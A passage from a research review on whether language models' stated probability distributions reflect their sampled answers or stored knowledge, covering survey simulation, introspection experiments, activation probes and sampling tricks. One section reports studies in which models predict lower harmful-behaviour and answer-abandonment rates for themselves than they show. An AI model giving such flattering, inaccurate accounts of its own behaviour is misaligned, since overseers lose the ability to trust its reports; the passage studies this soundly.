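In an illustration from the paper, a question about the importance of family has token probabilities of 21/65/10/4 and stated percentages of 40/35/15/10. In the mixture, the second option, which has the highest token probability, overtakes the first once $w$ exceeds about 0.10. At $w = 0.23$, the average for GPT-4.1, the first option gets 36% and the second 42%.

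Liu and colleagues tested the method on six models and the three datasets from Meister and colleagues' benchmark, naming a group in each prompt. The mixture had the same top answer as the token probabilities on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for stated distributions. However, the mixture was further from people's answers, with an average total variation distance of 0.338, compared with 0.288 for stated distributions.

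It's hard to say what the mixture describes. It describes the population worse than the stated distribution does, by five percentage points of TV. Its spread is close to that of human answers (an entropy of 0.73 against 0.75), but averaging a distribution that is too sharp with one that is too flat tends to produce that, and the higher TV shows that the probability is not on the right options. The mixture doesn't describe the model either. In the family example, it gives the second option 42%, but the model would choose that option 65% of the time at temperature 1 and always at temperature 0.

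The mixture reliably preserves only the model's top answer. A researcher could report that answer next to the stated distribution, leaving both unchanged. Liu and colleagues judge the mixture by "net utility", the rate of agreement on the top answer minus the total variation distance from people's answers. The mixture gains 24 points of agreement and adds five points of error, which looks like a good trade only because net utility weights a point of each equally.

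### Questions about words and sentences

Linguists faced the same problem earlier when they wanted to know whether asking a model about a sentence reveals the probability it gives that sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six now-obsolete models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. They gave each model the text "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" and measured the probability of "wings" as the next word. Then they put the same text inside a question about which word was most likely to come next and measured the probability of "wings" again. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give "wings" the same probability both times.

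The other tasks were to choose between two endings of a sentence, to judge whether a sentence was good English, and to pick the better of two sentences. The prompted answers agreed less with the measured probabilities as the task and the wording became less like next-word prediction. The measured probabilities were also usually better at identifying the sensible ending or the grammatical sentence. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

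Agreement between the two measures wouldn't prove self-knowledge, because if a model's answers and its probabilities are both right about English, they will agree with each other and with those of any other competent model. Showing self-knowledge would require evidence of privileged access, meaning information about the model's own state that an outside observer doesn't have.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test for this and ran it on 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For a pair of sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, a model's measured preference is

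$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \ln P(S_1) - \ln P(S_2)$$

Its prompted preference, $\Delta_{\text{prompt}}$, comes from the probabilities of its possible replies when asked about the sentences. Privileged access in model $A$ would mean that

$$\mathrm{corr}(\Delta_{\text{prompt}}^A, \Delta_{\text{direct}}^A) > \mathrm{corr}(\Delta_{\text{prompt}}^A, \Delta_{\text{direct}}^B)$$

even when model $B$ is almost identical to $A$, such as the same architecture trained on the same data from a different random starting point. The near-twin matters because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other, so its answers will tend to fit its own probabilities best even without privileged access.

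Song and colleagues found no such advantage. On 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed, no correlation exceeded 0.25, and a model's answers fitted its twin's probabilities about as well as its own. A second experiment, on next words, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right continuation, so the two measures couldn't agree there simply because both were correct.

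The prompts in these experiments asked which sentence was better English or which word was a better continuation, not which one the model itself would write. A model that correctly treated them as questions about English could produce these results. The results are therefore strong evidence against using such questions to measure a model's probabilities, but weaker evidence about what the model could report if asked for those probabilities directly.

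### Summarising one's own answers

For open questions, a model might describe its distribution in a sentence, such as "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille." In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) developed SelfReflect, a score for such summaries. They draw 50 answers from the model, then draw a new answer and hide one of its words. A second model predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. The score is the average Wasserstein distance between the two predictions, so a summary that carries the same information as the answers scores 0.

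The table shows the scores for four of the 20 models, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over three sets of factual questions. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Most probable answer only | Summary of possible answers | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 drawn answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi-4 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
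| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Without seeing any sampled answers, these models summarised their distributions no better than if they had just given their most probable answer. That baseline is strong because Qwen2.5-72B gave the same answer every time on half the questions. When the models first saw 20 of their own answers, they beat the baseline in 19 of 20 cases. So they can write the summary, but they seem to lack access to what they would have answered.

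Reasoning often introduced answers that the model would not otherwise have given. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5-72B's reasoned summary offered several answers even though its sampled answers all agreed. But the prompt asked the model to consider the possible answers, so listing plausible ones was a fair response. The reasoned summaries also included the correct answer slightly more often than the single answers did (74.1% against 71.3%), though naming more candidates makes that more likely. This experiment is therefore also consistent with the second reading.

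### Questions that name the model

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave Anthropic's Opus 4.7 a programming task and asked how likely its code would be to call certain built-in functions if it wrote the code several times. It answered 0.92, but only one of its five actual attempts called any of them. If the true rate were 0.92, a count that low would occur about once in 5,000 sets of five attempts, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

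Zeng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. The model predicted that it would use the function `max()` because that was "the idiomatic and most common choice". It was asked about its own code, but it answered based on what programmers usually write.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found the same pattern on a larger scale, using nine evaluations of behaviour and 12 model configurations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for each academic subject. The researchers then asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measurements.

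| Prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| About itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| About itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| About capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |

If models had privileged access to their own tendencies, the second row should show better results than the last two. The larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were not detectably more accurate about themselves than the smaller ones, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

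Naming the model changed the rates it predicted. When predicting harmful behaviour from a description, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would abandon correct answers 0% of the time in every subject. This suggests a third explanation for some mismatches, which is that the model takes "how often would you give in?" as a question about how it ought to behave and states a policy instead of estimating a rate.

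These rates are averages over many prompts, so they may be harder to report than the output distribution for a single prompt. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation that produces a reply represents a property of that reply, but that no single computation represents a rate across many situations.

Stated confidence doesn't seem to be a direct report of token probabilities either. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the log-probability of an answer explained only 4.9% of the variation in the confidence a model stated for it. The stated confidences were fairly stable between runs (a correlation of 0.63), so random noise doesn't explain the weak link. The two numbers needn't measure the same thing, so the weak link isn't necessarily an error.

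### Evidence that models predict themselves better

In the best-known positive result, *Looking Inward* (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, and fine-tuned other models on the same records of those replies. The models predicted their own replies better than the other models did. This advantage disappeared when the question was whether a user's hints would sway the answer. For some properties, typically of longer replies, the models did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour. This would make sense if a model predicts itself by simulating its reply internally, since a long reply wouldn't fit into the computation for a single token.

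Replications have been mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. Zeng and colleagues improved self-prediction in three models with reinforcement learning, but Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. They did find an advantage for self-prediction in one comparison, between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Blandfort and Pawar observed that the training also changes a model's behaviour, so the tuned model's predictions partly describe how it behaved before training.

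Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Me, Myself, and π* that, without fine-tuning, models predicted their own outputs better on average than other models did across four tasks (p = 0.021). However, the other models weren't nearly identical to the ones they predicted, so the advantage could arise solely because each model is more similar to itself than to the others, as Song and colleagues' design makes clear.

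One of the tasks comes close to asking for an output distribution. The researchers gave a model ethical dilemmas with two options and used ten runs with reasoning to estimate what it would choose. They then asked the model ten times, with no reasoning allowed, which option it would eventually choose. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were.

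GPT-5.2 may have had some access to the conclusion its reasoning would reach, or a request for a prediction may make a model analyze the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues examined the internals of a different model, Qwen3-32B, and found that the request spread its attention over more of the text. They suggest that this leads to a broader analysis, which would improve the prediction even if the model had no information about its own distribution.

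Even a correct self-report needs to be compared with what an outside observer can infer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which a model identified its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. A different model given the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as well, so the text alone was enough to identify it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, because the predictor and the predicted model have the same learned concepts. But it denies that this demonstrates awareness of how they process information.

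To separate the two readings for distributions, a researcher could ask a model how people would split on a survey item and, separately, how its own next 100 answers to that item would split. The researcher could then score each reply against both the survey and the 100 answers. A model with self-knowledge should give different percentages for the two questions, and its prediction about itself should fit its own answers better than a very similar model's answers. The wording has to make clear whose probability is meant, as in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), where one question is what probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next.

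## Testing whether the correct distribution is stored

Jang and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o's accurate percentages that "the knowledge is intact" and that only the sampling fails. A correct statement isn't enough to support this, because a model can state the right percentages without having stored them. Storage is a claim with three conditions:

- The model's weights contain the information.
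- The prompt did not supply it.
- Some method recovers it without having learned the answer itself.

The last condition matters most for probes, because researchers train them on labelled examples. If the training labels include a poll's real result of 60/40, the probe may output 60/40 for that poll even when the model contains no information about it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its definition of knowledge for single facts, which counts a scoring method only if nobody trained it on the fact in question.

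### Copying from the prompt

Most coin and dice experiments give the target distribution in the prompt, so a correct stated answer shows only that the model understood the request. Testing whether the model has stored the distribution means leaving the numbers out of the prompt, as in survey questions. GPT-4o was much less accurate on survey questions.

Examples in the prompt can supply part of the answer too. A model given a group's real percentages on five related questions can do fairly well by adjusting them slightly, so researchers should also score a baseline that copies the percentages from the most similar example.

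### Flat answers and the case of Mongolia

Opinion in some countries is split almost evenly on many questions, so any model that spreads probability almost evenly across the answers will appear to match it. Liu and colleagues found that, of the 66 countries and territories in the World Values Survey, Mongolia had the second-closest match to the distributions stated by OLMo-3.1-32B, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. A uniform guess explains most of the match. The scores below are one minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance, and the last column gives the share of the uniform guess's error that the model removed.

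| Country | Stated distributions | Uniform guess | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

Mongolia is level with the United States in the first column but far behind it in the last. Even the 46% isn't evidence of knowledge about Americans, because the prompt named no country.

Liu and colleagues instead correct the ranking by mixing in the model's token probabilities, which moves Mongolia from second place to tenth. They checked this method against a benchmark of everyday cultural knowledge. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the mixture's scores tracked the models' accuracy on each country more closely than the stated distributions did. But the check covers only 11 countries, which don't include Mongolia.

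A stricter test is to name the country in the question and then swap the model's answers between countries. If a model has stored information specific to Mongolia, the percentages it states for Mongolia should fit Mongolian opinion better than those it states for Peru or Egypt. The same test can be done by swapping answers between questions with the same number of options. If the model gives the same generic distribution each time, whether flat or peaked in the middle, swapping will not worsen the fit.

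### Remembered tables and worked-out figures

Survey organisations publish their results, so a model may have been trained on them. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on the 2022 CES, a large American election survey. The survey data came out in March 2023, before the model's training cutoff of October 2023. The paper considers it unlikely that the training data included tables for each demographic group, but can't rule it out because OpenAI doesn't disclose what the data contain.

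A memorised table still counts as stored under the definition above. But if a model could have recalled the answers, its accuracy doesn't show that it could predict how people would answer a question nobody has asked before. Questions that pollsters first asked after the training cutoff can test this ability, because a model that relies on recall should do no better on them than a generic guess.

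The model may also work the figure out from related facts. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, asked a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, what share of mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, were seriously overdue in 2019. The model started from a national average it only partly remembered and considered whether Hurricane Sandy, seven years earlier, still affected the figure. The percentage may not have been stored in the network before the model worked it out, though everything it used came from the weights.

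Recalled answers show different patterns from estimated ones. When Buckmann and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for the populations of American counties, many answers were exactly right, especially for large counties. For less familiar statistics, its answers clustered on a few values, as estimates tend to. Cases where the related facts suggest the wrong figure, such as Washington in the test on US states, also help distinguish recall from estimation.

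### Surveys with the results switched

A model with its own expectation about a survey's result should resist a false description of that result. *Reliability of Distribution Predictions by LLMs* (Suzuki, Katayama and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten open-weight models, using 714 three-option polls from Yahoo! News in Japan.

The researchers described each result without giving percentages, for example by ranking the answers, and asked the model for the distribution. They then repeated the test with two kinds of false description. The first swapped the two most popular answers, and the second swapped the most and least popular. For example, when a poll asked who would win baseball's World Series, 81% chose the Dodgers, 14% the Yankees and 5% "not sure". The second kind of false description was based on a result with 81% for "not sure" and 5% for the Dodgers. In some conditions, the model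 first wrote an explanation of the false result, which the researchers then used as the description.

They scored the predictions against whichever distribution the description matched. Since the true and false versions contain the same three percentages, a model that only follows the description should score equally well on both. A lower score on the false version suggests that something other than the prompt influenced the answer.

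Scores fell more for reversed results than for swapped ones. The larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the false descriptions more than the smaller ones, which tended to accept them. OLMo-2-13B became more resistant between supervised tuning and preference training. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the same stage of training made OLMo-2's samples worse, so a model's expectations about surveys can apparently gain influence while its sampling gets worse.

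The study is good evidence that larger models use information of their own, but that information may be very coarse. To reject the reversed baseball poll, a model only needs to have learned that "not sure" rarely gets 81% of a vote, not that the Dodgers got 81% instead of 60%. The score could also fall because the strange description confused the model, so it would help to measure whether the predictions moved towards the real result.

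### Comparing errors question by question

Jang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's sampling fails only on questions where it doesn't know the distribution. For their 100 survey questions, they compared the error of the percentages GPT-4o stated with the error of its simulated respondents' pooled answers. The two errors had almost no correlation (0.008), and the stated percentages had the lower error even on the 25 questions where they were least accurate.

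This answers a practical question, since GPT-4o's ignorance about a survey item was no reason to prefer sampling. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model stores the correct distribution. If a model gives the same answer every time it is sampled, the error of those samples doesn't depend on the percentages it would have stated. On a question that splits 40/25/15/12/8, always giving the most popular answer has an error of 0.60, while a uniform guess has an error of 0.25. A model that knew nothing about the question could therefore state an even split and still have a much lower error than the sampled answers.

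The lack of correlation is also hard to interpret. Ignorance should raise both errors, which would produce a positive correlation. Flat stated distributions would produce a negative one, because an even split has its largest error on lopsided questions, where a collapsed answer has its smallest error if it picks the popular option. The two effects could cancel out. With 100 questions, the data are also compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.2 in either direction.

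GPT-4o must have supplied the survey percentages from its weights, since they weren't in the prompt. A swap test and a comparison with a uniform guess can show whether the percentages reflect specific knowledge of each question. Jang and colleagues note that nobody can verify a stated distribution in advance for a population without survey data.

### Activations that forecast the next number

A probe uses the model's activations instead of its written answer. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) used probes to test whether a model's activations contain the distribution of a number before the model starts writing it.

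Researchers gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers as text and had it continue the series 100 times. They used the spread of these continuations as the model's output distribution for the next number. They then recorded activations from the final eight layers at the last token of the prompt, and trained probes to predict features of that distribution, such as its mean and median. Llama-2 writes one digit per token, so its output shows whether a number is in the tens or the thousands only after several steps, but the probe has to predict this before the first digit.

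Numbers of very different sizes are awkward to learn together, because an error of 1% on 10,000 outweighs an error of 100% on 10. So the probe has two parts. One gives a probability $p_m$ to each order of magnitude $m$, and the other predicts the value $r_m$ that the number would have after division by $10^m$. For 347, the right answers are $m=2$ and $r=3.47$. The final prediction adds up the three most probable magnitudes:

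$$\hat y = \sum_{m} p_m\, r_m\, 10^m$$

The probe got the magnitude right more than 90% of the time. For series between −1 and 1, it predicted the model's average answer with a mean squared error of 0.006, a typical miss of about 0.08. Using the average of the series as the prediction gave a mean squared error of 0.035, a typical miss of about 0.19.

To recover the whole distribution, Piskorz and colleagues trained a similar probe to predict seven percentiles. They used pinball loss, which scores percentile forecasts, with the model's own samples in place of real outcomes. On new series of the same kind, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the samples. When they trained the probe on artificial series and tested it on real ones, such as numbers of births or air passengers, the 90% intervals contained only 68% of the samples.

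The activations thus contain a good deal of information about the spread of the model's upcoming answers. But they also encode the input series, and the probe may be learning to forecast partly from that. A network trained on the raw numbers would be a stricter baseline for the probe than the average of the series.

The experiment can't show that a model stores a correct distribution when its outputs follow a wrong one, because the probe's labels are the model's own samples. If Llama-2 always continued a series with the same wrong number, a perfect probe would predict that number with certainty. The probe's forecasts were about as far from the true next value as the model's, with mean squared errors of 0.0562 and 0.0555 respectively. A probe of this kind applied to GPT-4o's 70/30 prompt should predict that the answer will be A.

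### Facts a model can recognise but doesn't produce

Showing hidden knowledge requires labels that come from the world and questions that the probe hasn't seen. Gekhman and colleagues met both requirements for single facts, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product. For each of about 1,700 questions, they drew 1,000 answers from a model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then considered pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and defined knowledge of a question as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Any method that uses the model can supply the scores.

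One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The candidates included two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model gave the right answer the higher probability in three pairs. When the model was asked whether each answer was true, the probability of "True" was higher for the right answer in five pairs. A linear probe on the activations, trained on other questions, scored the right answer higher in all eight.

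Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the best method based on token probabilities. The advantage ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts, so sampling alone would have suggested that the model didn't know it.

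Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible method that uses only token probabilities, but they tried only three, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. Still, the probe can't have learned the test answers from its labels, so its result is much stronger evidence of storage than that of a probe trained on the model's own output.

Ranking answers doesn't produce percentages, so the method must be adapted to test for a stored distribution. A researcher could use whole distributions as the candidate answers and train a probe on some survey questions to tell real results from false ones. The false candidates would have to be as plausible as the real ones, such as another country's real result on the same question. Otherwise the probe could succeed just by learning to reject unlikely results, such as 81% of people answering "not sure".

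### Labels can teach the probe the answer

Buckmann and colleagues come closer to testing for distributions, since a figure such as the unemployment rate is a split between two outcomes. They gave Llama 3 8B the start of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and trained a linear model on the activations at the last word. They tested the linear model on counties in states left out of its training data. On common statistics such as population, Llama's written answers were at least as good as the linear model's estimates. On rarer ones, such as overdue mortgages, the linear model ranked the counties much better, often after training on only a few dozen examples.

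Keeping the test counties separate doesn't fully satisfy the third condition. The activations may encode only that a county is poor and rural, and the probe may learn from the labels that such counties tend to have more overdue mortgages. A probe trained on other statistics should still work if the model encodes every number in the same way, but such probes usually did worse than the written answers.

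Another of their experiments avoids this problem by training a network on correct values for the other statistics but only on the model's own written answers for the statistic of interest. The network's estimates beat the written answers by 7 percentage points of rank correlation on average, so the model could evidently provide more information than its written answers contained. Fitting many counties at once may have smoothed out rounding and stray errors in those answers. But rank correlation measures only the order of the counties, so estimates that were all double the correct values would still get a perfect score.

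Even a successful probe may respond to words rather than to the quantity they describe. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) shows that activations from a small model for central-bank text can predict inflation to some extent. It proposes testing such a probe on sentences about birds. If the probe tracks the economy, its predictions for these sentences should not differ from its predictions for random noise.

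Fine-tuning the whole model raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models on the results of 3,362 survey questions reduced the distance to human answers by up to 46%, and that the models also did well on surveys not used in training. Some of the improvement may come from knowledge the models already had, but the training also teaches them how groups tend to answer, so their final accuracy doesn't measure what the original models had stored.

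### Vote shares without vote labels

The closest work on opinion distributions does not use survey results as labels. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, studied six national elections with seven open-weight models. They trained probes to recognise which party a position belongs to, using party positions from voting-advice websites, so the labels contain no information about how people voted.

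Each layer of the network adds a set of fixed vectors to the activations, scaled up or down according to the prompt. Some of these vectors make a party's name more likely as the next word, and Ball and colleagues used the probes to find them. They then described voters by traits such as age, education and political views, measured how strongly each description activated each party's vectors, and averaged the results over many descriptions. They compared these averages, and the model's token probabilities, with election surveys.

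The averages were often closer to the surveys, especially for traits such as age and education in the United States and Britain. Several controls support this interpretation of the vectors. Probes trained on shuffled party labels performed near chance. Amplifying the chosen vectors made party names more likely even when the question was about ice cream, while amplifying random vectors had no significant effect. Putting the same party positions in the prompt often gave worse forecasts than using the vectors did, so access to that information doesn't explain the results.

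But the researchers compared the method only with token probabilities, which are usually too concentrated in tuned models. An average over many activations is likely to be flatter, and could be more accurate for that reason alone, as with Mongolia. The descriptions also followed the survey's mix of ages and other traits, which could add to the agreement. A useful baseline would give every description the same activation, to show how much accuracy remains when the model contributes nothing. The results also varied by country, and the researchers' analysis of how much the method helps included only the cases where it had beaten token probabilities. The experiment makes it plausible that the model stores information about voters, but it doesn't establish that the model stores a correct distribution of votes when its token probabilities are wrong.

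### Planting a distribution

With real surveys, it's difficult to tell whether a model remembers a distribution or is guessing it well. An invented distribution avoids this problem because the researcher knows exactly what the model was taught about it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) used this approach, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short programs that toss a named coin and print a single result, H or T. No example mentioned a probability. The researchers then asked the models about each coin's chance of heads.

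The answers contained information about the coin's bias, even though they weren't accurate in absolute terms. Models trained on a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads gave the answer "0.8" more probability than models trained on a 0.7 coin did. This difference was enough to tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the models must have combined many examples. GPT-3.5 couldn't do this with up to 200 examples in its prompt, which suggests that training stored something about the bias itself and that the model wasn't recalling separate tosses when asked.

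An extension could test for a correct distribution behind a wrong output:

1. Invent 200 towns and give each a random split between answers A and B on some question, unrelated to the town's name.
2. Fine-tune a model on several hundred individual answers from each town, with no percentages.
3. Post-train it on ordinary instructions until it gives the same answer every time for each town.
4. Train a probe on its activations for 150 of the towns, using the true splits as labels.
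5. Test the probe on the other 50.

Trained on the labels for 150 towns, the probe can learn how the model represents a share. Each town's split is independent of the others, so those labels provide no information about the splits in the remaining towns. Real counties are different, because one county's statistics help to predict another's.

The probe has to beat both a uniform guess and a baseline that uses only the model's upcoming answer. If the model always answers A for a town, A is probably the majority answer there, and the activations will show that the model is about to say A. Suppose the splits are spread evenly from 0/100 to 100/0 and the model always gives the majority answer. Its samples then have an average TV of 0.25, while a probe that reads only the upcoming answer and always assigns it 75% has an average TV of 0.125. Only an error clearly below 0.125 would show that the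 activations contain more than the majority answer.

| Control | Result expected if the splits are stored |
|---|---|
| The same probe on the model before step 2 | No better than a fixed guess |
| Test towns' names shuffled | Accuracy disappears |
| A probe trained on the model's own samples | Predicts the single repeated answer |
| Activations shifted along the probe's direction | Stated percentages or token probabilities shift too |

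The final control tests whether the model uses the information. A probe can find a pattern that has no influence on any answer. Such a pattern would count as stored under the definition but would do little to explain the model's stated answers. A positive result would also apply most directly to distributions learned by fine-tuning, because facts about real populations are scattered through pretraining text in many forms and a model may store them differently.

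### When every method fails

A model may have stored a distribution even if a test fails to recover it. In another task from *Connecting the Dots*, the training examples came from a random mixture of two unnamed functions. After training, GPT-3.5's sampled answers reproduced the mixture almost perfectly, but the model did only somewhat better than chance when asked which functions it had been using.

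How a model is asked also affects what it reports. OLMo-2-7B stated survey distributions badly when it had to answer immediately and much better when it could reason first. Probes are also limited, because each one reads only certain layers and detects only certain kinds of pattern. A linear probe, for example, may miss information that depends on a combination of activations. Gekhman and colleagues point out that there are too many ways to read a network to search them all, so although one successful probe can demonstrate hidden knowledge, a failure to find it doesn't show that it's absent.

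Planted distributions can make a negative result more informative. If the same prompts and probes recover nearly all the planted distributions in a model but find nothing about Democrats' taste in books, for example, the model probably has no comparable information about their taste in books. If they also miss most of the planted distributions, the methods are too weak to support a conclusion either way.

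## Making samples follow the stated distribution

Once a model has stated "A 70%, B 30%", a program can do the sampling. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns A if the number is below 0.7 and B otherwise. A thousand draws then need only one call to the model. Gu and colleagues point out that conventional reinforcement-learning agents work the same way, with code outside the network choosing the action. Other methods leave more of the sampling to the model and are useful mainly where code can't do all of it.

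### Letting code draw

External sampling works well when the possible answers fit in a list and the draws don't depend on one another. For numbers, the model can name a distribution family and its parameters instead of writing a list, and a statistics library can then draw the samples. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that Arabi and colleagues tested, gave the right family and parameters for at least 90% of its targets in each of five common families. Its written lists of outcomes were much worse, with a median total variation distance of 0.71 from the target on five less common families.

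Free text is harder because nobody can list every possible poem or story. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) also includes requests such as "tell me a random city", where the prompt gives neither the valid answers nor their probabilities. Code can still choose any feature whose possible values can be listed. For the medical quiz questions described earlier, a program could pick the letter of the correct answer and tell the model to write a question to match. That would balance the letters, but the questions could still all be about the same few diseases.

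Drawing each answer separately doesn't work for simulated people, because one person's answers are correlated. Suppose half of a population supports both of two policies and the other half opposes both. Each question splits 50/50, so a program that draws the two answers separately makes about half of its simulated people support one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in the population does. The model could state percentages for all four combinations in this example, but a survey of 20 questions with four options each has about a trillion combinations.

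A researcher can instead draw each simulated person's answers one at a time. The model states a distribution for the first question, code draws an answer from it, and the next prompt includes that answer and the second question. This preserves whatever relationships between answers the model has learned. However, it takes a call for nearly every question for each simulated person, while separate draws take only one call per question in total.

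### A random string written by the model

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) prompt the model to write a random string and then compute its choice from that string, so the whole draw happens within the model's reply.

For a 70/30 choice between A and B, the model might write "k7Qz". The standard character codes, 107, 55, 81 and 122, add up to 365, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10. If remainders 0 to 6 mean A and 7 to 9 mean B, the answer is A. Models often used this method for even splits without being told to. For uneven splits, they often chose a more complicated formula that also depends on the order of the characters.

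The string can be far from random and still give nearly random choices. If the model writes $n$ independent characters and divides their sum by $M$ to choose evenly among $M$ options, the TV from an even split is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the TV between the distribution of the remainder of the $i$-th character's code and an even split. (This proof is for prime $M$, but there is also a more general version.) Suppose a model is flipping a fair coin and 70% of its characters have even codes, so that every $d_i$ is 0.2. The coin is then off by 20 percentage points with one character, 8 with two and 0.005 with ten.

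This probably explains why the method succeeds where making up a number between 0 and 1 failed. GPT-4o's numbers varied too little to change its answer, but every character in a sum can change the remainder. The formula assumes that the characters are independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for characters that depend on one another, provided that each stays somewhat unpredictable. If the model writes the same string every time, no formula can make its answers vary.

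They tested five models with 100 calls per target and ran the whole test ten times. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, multiplied by 1,000, for a 30/70 coin and for a choice among nine options, where one has a 36% chance and the others have 8% each.

| Model | Coin, plain request | Coin, with string | Nine options, plain request | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
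| GPT-4o | 117 | 9.6 | 290 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 3.5 | 297 | 45 |
| o4-mini-high | 86 | 13.1 | 62 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2.5 | 261 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 1.5 | 138 | 18 |
| Random number generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 14 | 14 |

GPT-4o's 117 is the score for answering tails every time, and it didn't vary between runs, so the model must have given the same answer in all 1,000 calls. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which both write long reasoning traces before they answer, came close to a real random number generator. In a separate test on another model, longer reasoning made the random numbers more uniform.

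For DeepSeek-R1, the best alternative was to use 50 paraphrases of the prompt and shuffle the options. This worked well for even splits but less well for uneven ones, since removing position bias doesn't produce a 70/30 split. Supplying a fresh random string from outside also helped, though less than the model's own string when the target was uneven. Misaki and Akiba suggest that models write strings that are easier for them to calculate with.

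The method also helps with open-ended writing, where code can't draw from a list. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many distinct responses a model gives to the same request, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.2 distinct responses out of eight with the string and 4.7 when the prompt only asked for variety. Raising the temperature to 1.0 gave 5.6. In creative tasks, the model often wrote a template and used different parts of the string to fill in the details. These scores measure variety, so they don't show that the responses follow any particular distribution.

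Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong. A model can also take a shortcut, such as using only the first character, which brings its bias back. Simply including a random string in the prompt doesn't seem to help. When Arabi and colleagues put one at the start of Qwen2.5-1.5B's prompt, the error was 0.546, compared with 0.542 with a fixed string.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposed answer

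*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard statistical technique, rejection sampling, for language models. In the adapted method, called verbalized rejection sampling, code draws an answer from a simple distribution and the model decides whether to keep it. If the model rejects the answer, the code draws another.

Let $p(x)$ be the target probability of answer $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability that code proposes it. The model should accept $x$ with probability

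$$A(x)=\frac{p(x)}{M\,q(x)}, \qquad M=\max_x\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

$M$ now stands for the largest ratio of an outcome's stated probability to its proposal probability. For a coin with a 70% chance of heads and proposals from a fair coin, $M$ is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should accept heads with probability 0.7/(1.4 × 0.5) = 1 and tails with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 0.43. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts on average all 50 heads and about 21 of the 50 tails, so 70% of the accepted flips are heads.

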